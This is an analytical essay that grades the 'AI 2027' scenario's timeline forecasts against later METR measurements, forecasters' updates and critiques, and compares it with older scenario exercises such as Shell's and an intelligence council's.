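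Even at 65% of the story's pace, change would be very fast. In the story, AI advances from automated programming to superintelligence over the whole of 2027, starting 21 months after publication. At the slower pace, those 21 months would become 32, so the advance would start in late 2027 and end in mid-2029.

By August 2026 the estimate had risen to between 70% and 90%, according to Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Part of the rise may have come from dropping some older predictions, including those for mid-2025 test scores, which had contained one of their worst misses. They named their prediction about public attention to AI as their biggest error, because the survey they had chosen to measure it showed no increase.

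For comparison, the State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own one-year forecasts from 2018 to 2025. It counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong, so people who follow AI closely got only about half of these forecasts fully right. This is a rough standard, because some forecasters choose harder questions than others.

### Forecasts that moved in both directions

The authors have changed their dates several times since publication. The table gives the year by which Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland each thought an event was as likely as not to have happened. In the forecasts made from February to August 2026, the event is automated coding, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software. The forecasts made in 2025 are for similar but not identical milestones.

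| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2030 |
| February 2026 | 2029 | Early 2030s |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Earlier by a similar amount |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

FutureSearch, a forecasting company whose staff had studied the original models in Berkeley, had expected slower progress because of research bottlenecks, commercial incentives and government intervention. The AI Futures Project, which published "AI 2027", moved towards that view during 2025. It moved back in early 2026, according to its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

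The biggest change came in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. With such AI, a company would do better using AI researchers alone than using the world's best human researchers without AI. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo had given only a 50% chance that this would happen before 2029. The November update also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to outdo top experts at virtually every task would arrive before 2028.

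Their main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI alone, five months ahead of the story. The most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November.

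The METR estimate is important but uncertain evidence. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the analyst treats the test scores, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate, just as they can't check Shell's claim to have gained billions from its scenarios.

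People who follow the field closely disagreed about how far to change their minds. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that the companies had been reporting such a speed-up for months and that nobody should have been surprised. But in *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz 2026), he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worried that some people were treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than as one possibility.

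Two weeks later, METR published its next report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Models are improving exponentially at work a computer can check, such as programming, but are weaker where success depends on judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

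An AI that replaces human researchers needs some of that judgement, especially in choosing which experiments to run. The evidence on whether AI can do this is mixed. In preliminary results from P-Zero Research, which the AI Futures Project cited in August, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at this skill, but only on tasks with checkable answers.

### How much depends on the starting figure

In August, the authors' favourite method for forecasting when coding would be automated was simple enough to repeat by hand. They estimated how many times faster AI made programmers at AI companies and subtracted one to get the gain. They then assumed the gain would keep doubling at a steady rate until it reached the level that automated coding implies.

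Kokotajlo put the present speed-up at 2 times, a gain of 1. He thought the gain doubled every five months and that automated coding corresponds to a speed-up of 20 times, a gain of 19. Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028 when counted from August 2026. The table repeats the calculation with other starting figures the authors discussed.

| Speed-up in August 2026 | Where the figure comes from | Doublings needed | Automated coding |
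|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 times | Low end of a METR study | 8.9 | Spring 2030 |
| 1.2 times | High end of the same study | 6.6 | May 2029 |
| 2 times | Kokotajlo's estimate | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| 4 times | Survey of Anthropic staff | 2.7 | September 2027 |

Changing only the starting figure moves the date by more than two and a half years. METR thought its own figures were too low, because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part in a study that sometimes denied it to them. The staff survey's figure is probably too high. In a METR experiment in 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The intelligence council had a similar problem in 2000, when its forecast for Pakistan began from a population figure that was too low.

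### Panels with later dates

The Forecasting Research Institute polls panels of AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments). These panels have generally expected AI to match skilled professionals across office work much later than the AI Futures Project has.

Definitions can explain some of the gap, because a milestone that covers every office job could come years later if just one occupation is hard to automate. The rest comes from different views of how AI will develop.

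Such panels have underestimated AI progress before. In a tournament the same institute ran in 2022, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. But that forecast covered a single test, and replacing professionals in every office job involves much more than passing tests. The miss is a reason to move the panels' dates earlier, but it doesn't show by how much.

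### What carries over from the older exercises

The people who write AI scenarios form a small circle, as the scenario writers of 2000 did. Kokotajlo based his doubling time partly on the opinions of Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt. In August he was struck that three methods of estimating when coding would be automated gave nearly the same answer, and he became slightly more confident. But he had chosen the inputs for all three, and he and his co-authors acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Several of the methods in the November update also depend on the same METR report or on Anthropic's internal data. Their agreement is weak evidence for the same reason that agreement between Shell and the IPCC was.

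"AI 2027" also assumes in both endings that one company is clearly ahead, whereas the real leaders have been within about two months of one another. It assumes, too, that automating AI research leads to superintelligence within a year. Neither ending has progress slowing because the research itself gets harder, so the scenario can't help a government prepare for that.

Scenario writers also often want something from their readers. Shell wanted its managers to accept global markets, and Schwartz and Leyden wanted people to believe in the boom. "AI 2027" was written by people who want AI companies to slow down, and in November they called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. This doesn't make their forecasts wrong, but it is a reason to look for futures they left out, especially ones in which a pause would sacrifice a great deal and prevent little harm.

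Vivid detail can mislead readers about probability, as it did with the Pentagon's climate study. On the day AI 2027 was published, Kokotajlo already thought 2028 was a more likely midpoint than 2027. Alexander wrote in his blog post that the story was faster than roughly 80% of possible futures, but the title gives only the year.

### Where the new scenarios differ

The council and Shell looked ahead fifteen to twenty years, while most of "AI 2027" covers less than three. Governments and companies usually change little in three years, which should make forecasting easier. But if AI does speed up its own development, several years of ordinary progress could happen in one, and a two-year forecast could be as hard as a ten-year one used to be. The shorter horizon therefore helps "AI 2027" most in the period before the speed-up, which is also the period its authors have graded.

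Kokotajlo and his colleagues also give probabilities, whereas the council's growth forecast of 2000 had no range. In August Lifland gave a 10% chance of automated coding by June 2027 and a 90% chance by October 2070. Anyone who remembers only the middle date will miss how uncertain the forecast is. The 43-year range also makes it hard to refute, although the early part can be checked soon.

Regular correction is perhaps the biggest improvement. The authors graded their story ten months after publishing it, and they keep dated versions of their forecasts online. The intelligence council commissioned only one known review of its series in 24 years. But someone who revises often, predicting 2028, then 2029, then 2027, can later point to whichever was closest. A fair scorer would grade every version and weight each by how long it stood.

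AI forecasters also have more measurements to work with, although their main one, METR's time horizon, is disputed. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how the results change if the estimates of how long tasks take humans are wrong. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in those estimates could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend is therefore more reliable than any claim that a model can do, say, eight hours of work.

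Equal steps on METR's chart may not be equally difficult either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyses 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and shows that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This affects the early part of the trend more than recent progress, because difficulty for AI rises almost regularly with task length among longer tasks.

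The sharpest criticism of the measure is in Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). Using data on real work inside AI companies, Naam calculated that, at an 80% success rate, the task lengths in "AI 2027" are 111 times those at OpenAI and 114 times those at Google. Estimates based on METR's tests were also too high, by factors of 33 and 41.

Dividing one set of ratios by the other separates two problems. The task lengths in "AI 2027" are about three times the estimates based on METR's tests, a gap of six or seven months of progress if task lengths double every four months. The remaining factor of 33 to 41 comes from the difference between tidy test tasks and messy real work. The first problem means that progress is somewhat behind the scenario's schedule. The second could matter much more, because the scenario's speed-up depends on AI doing real research.

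### Does the record suggest that fast scenarios are too fast?

The scenario exercises from around 2000 don't give readers a general reason to discount "AI 2027" as overexcited. Their authors often expected change to be slower than it was, as with China's growth, the fall in the price of solar panels and the number of people online in the Middle East.

The scenarios also placed some things much too early, including fuel-cell cars, people on Mars and the collapse of the Atlantic current. The errors roughly track whether a technology was already spreading. Solar panels and the internet were spreading quickly when the scenarios were written, and each improvement attracted more users. Fuel-cell cars had hardly any customers, so predictions of their takeoff rested on hopes about future costs. AI in 2026 is more like solar panels, with rapid measured progress and paying customers. Forecasters in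 the survey cited in the AI Futures Project's February grading underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue by about half.

The pattern comes from a few cases, and it applies better to the technology's capabilities than to how society uses it. Solar panels, for example, became cheap far sooner than Shell expected, yet fossil fuels still supplied most of the world's energy.

### The case against detailed stories

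A detailed story can get most of its claims right, despite the mathematical objection that each added claim makes the whole less likely. Suppose a story makes 50 independent claims, each with a 90% chance of being right. The chance that all 50 are right is 0.9 to the fiftieth power, or about 0.5%, but the reader should still expect 45 to be right, which would be an excellent record.

When judging a detailed story, it therefore helps to separate the claims that the outcome depends on from details that hardly affect it, such as whether the leading company has one rival or three. Superintelligence in "AI 2027" depends on four steps: AI automates programming, AI then also learns to choose good experiments, there is enough computing power to run them, and nobody stops the work. If each step had a 70% chance once the previous ones had happened, the chance of all four would be about 24%.

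Kokotajlo and Lifland describe the story as a concrete trajectory they can later use to check whether events are roughly on track and to adjust the expected speed. They don't claim that it will come true in detail. A vaguer story would have been more likely to be right, but they couldn't have graded it. They also offered prizes for alternative scenarios, so that readers could compare the story with others. This is a good defence of writing the story, but it gives less support to adjusting only the speed, which assumes that events will take the same path. If real work stays much harder for AI than test tasks, the path will be different.

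The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a different objection in their April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They treat inventing a method, building products with it, and adopting those products as separate steps. Adoption is slow because organisations have to change how they work, and because mistakes in fields like medicine or law can do serious harm. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign whole buildings around them. On this view, AI could pass almost every test and still change the economy only gradually.

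The defence of "AI 2027" is that its story doesn't need hospitals or law firms to adopt anything quickly, because the decisive step happens inside AI companies, which can start using a new model the day it works. METR's findings at Anthropic favour this defence, while Naam's data on messy work inside OpenAI and Google favour the critics. Late in 2025, members of both camps published a joint list of points they agreed on, including that AI will behave like a normal technology until it reaches something like full human ability. They still disagree about how soon that could happen and how abruptly.

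Slow adoption also helps explain why the social developments in AI scenarios have lagged behind the technical ones. It explains why Kokotajlo's date for propaganda was too early, and may explain the public's flat interest in AI. It is a weaker reason to doubt the technical dates, which depend mainly on what a few companies do.

### Checking one passage

The mid-2026 chapter of "AI 2027", headed "China Wakes Up", describes China's share of the world's AI computing power and how far its models trail the best American ones. In the story, China's leader then decides to bring the country's AI research together under its leading company, called DeepCent. Chinese spies consider stealing an American model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone with the right computers run it. The table sorts these claims by kind and shows how each stood in August 2026, when the AI Futures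 Project graded the chapter.

| Claim for mid-2026 | Kind | Position in August 2026 | Trust the older record supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power | Measured trend | Still a reasonable estimate, but data are poor | Fairly high for a year or two |
| Chinese models are about six months behind | Pace | About seven months | Moderate |
| China's leader begins to nationalise AI research | Institutional response | No sign of it | Low |
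| Most new chips go to one huge site beside a nuclear power station | Institutional response | No sign of it | Low |
| The leading American company can keep out criminal gangs and disloyal staff | Institutional response | Not yet true of Anthropic or OpenAI | Low |
| China plans to steal a model's weights, and officials discuss blockading Taiwan | Shock | Outsiders can't tell | Very low for the date, higher for the kind of event |

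The two claims that held up were close to what a reader would have predicted by assuming that nothing would change. China "maintains" its share of computing power in the story, and Chinese models had trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. The authors still deserve credit for resisting a more dramatic prediction. The council's only accurate number in the table of twelve claims, on nuclear energy, was also close to a no-change forecast.

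The older exercises were most accurate on measured trends. Simple extrapolation predicted world population almost exactly and the billion-transistor chip to within a few years. It should also work for computing power over a year or two, because companies order chips and build data centres well in advance. China's share of computing power is less certain than the world total, because it depends on smuggling and export rules, and nobody publishes a reliable count.

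Claims about pace deserve less trust. The council foresaw China's rise but misjudged its speed. The AI Futures Project first estimated that events were moving at 65% of the pace its story predicted, then at 70% to 90%, and later that the speed-up of research was five months ahead of the story. A planner could reasonably assume that Chinese companies will stay within a year of American ones, but it would be unwise to rely on a lag of exactly six months, especially if American companies keep their best models to themselves.

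The exercises from around 2000 were least accurate about how governments would respond, most clearly over Iraq and free trade. "AI 2027" has the same weakness. It explains why China's leader might change course, but nothing forced the change to come in mid-2026, or at all. Kokotajlo's successful forecast of chip controls shows that such forecasts can be right about the kind of action a government will take, so officials should have a plan for a nationalised Chinese AI programme without assuming a date.

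In August the authors clarified that their forecasts assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Only some of them had been assuming this all along. The condition is fair for the new forecasts, but it doesn't excuse a missed date in the original story.

AI 2027 works out the theft much more fully than Schwartz and Leyden worked out any of their ten spoilers. It gives the spies a motive, describes the obstacle they face, and shows them weighing whether to steal the current model or wait for a better one. Anthropic and OpenAI can improve their security without believing the story's date for the theft, February 2027. The August grading suggests that the theft would be easier than it is in the story.
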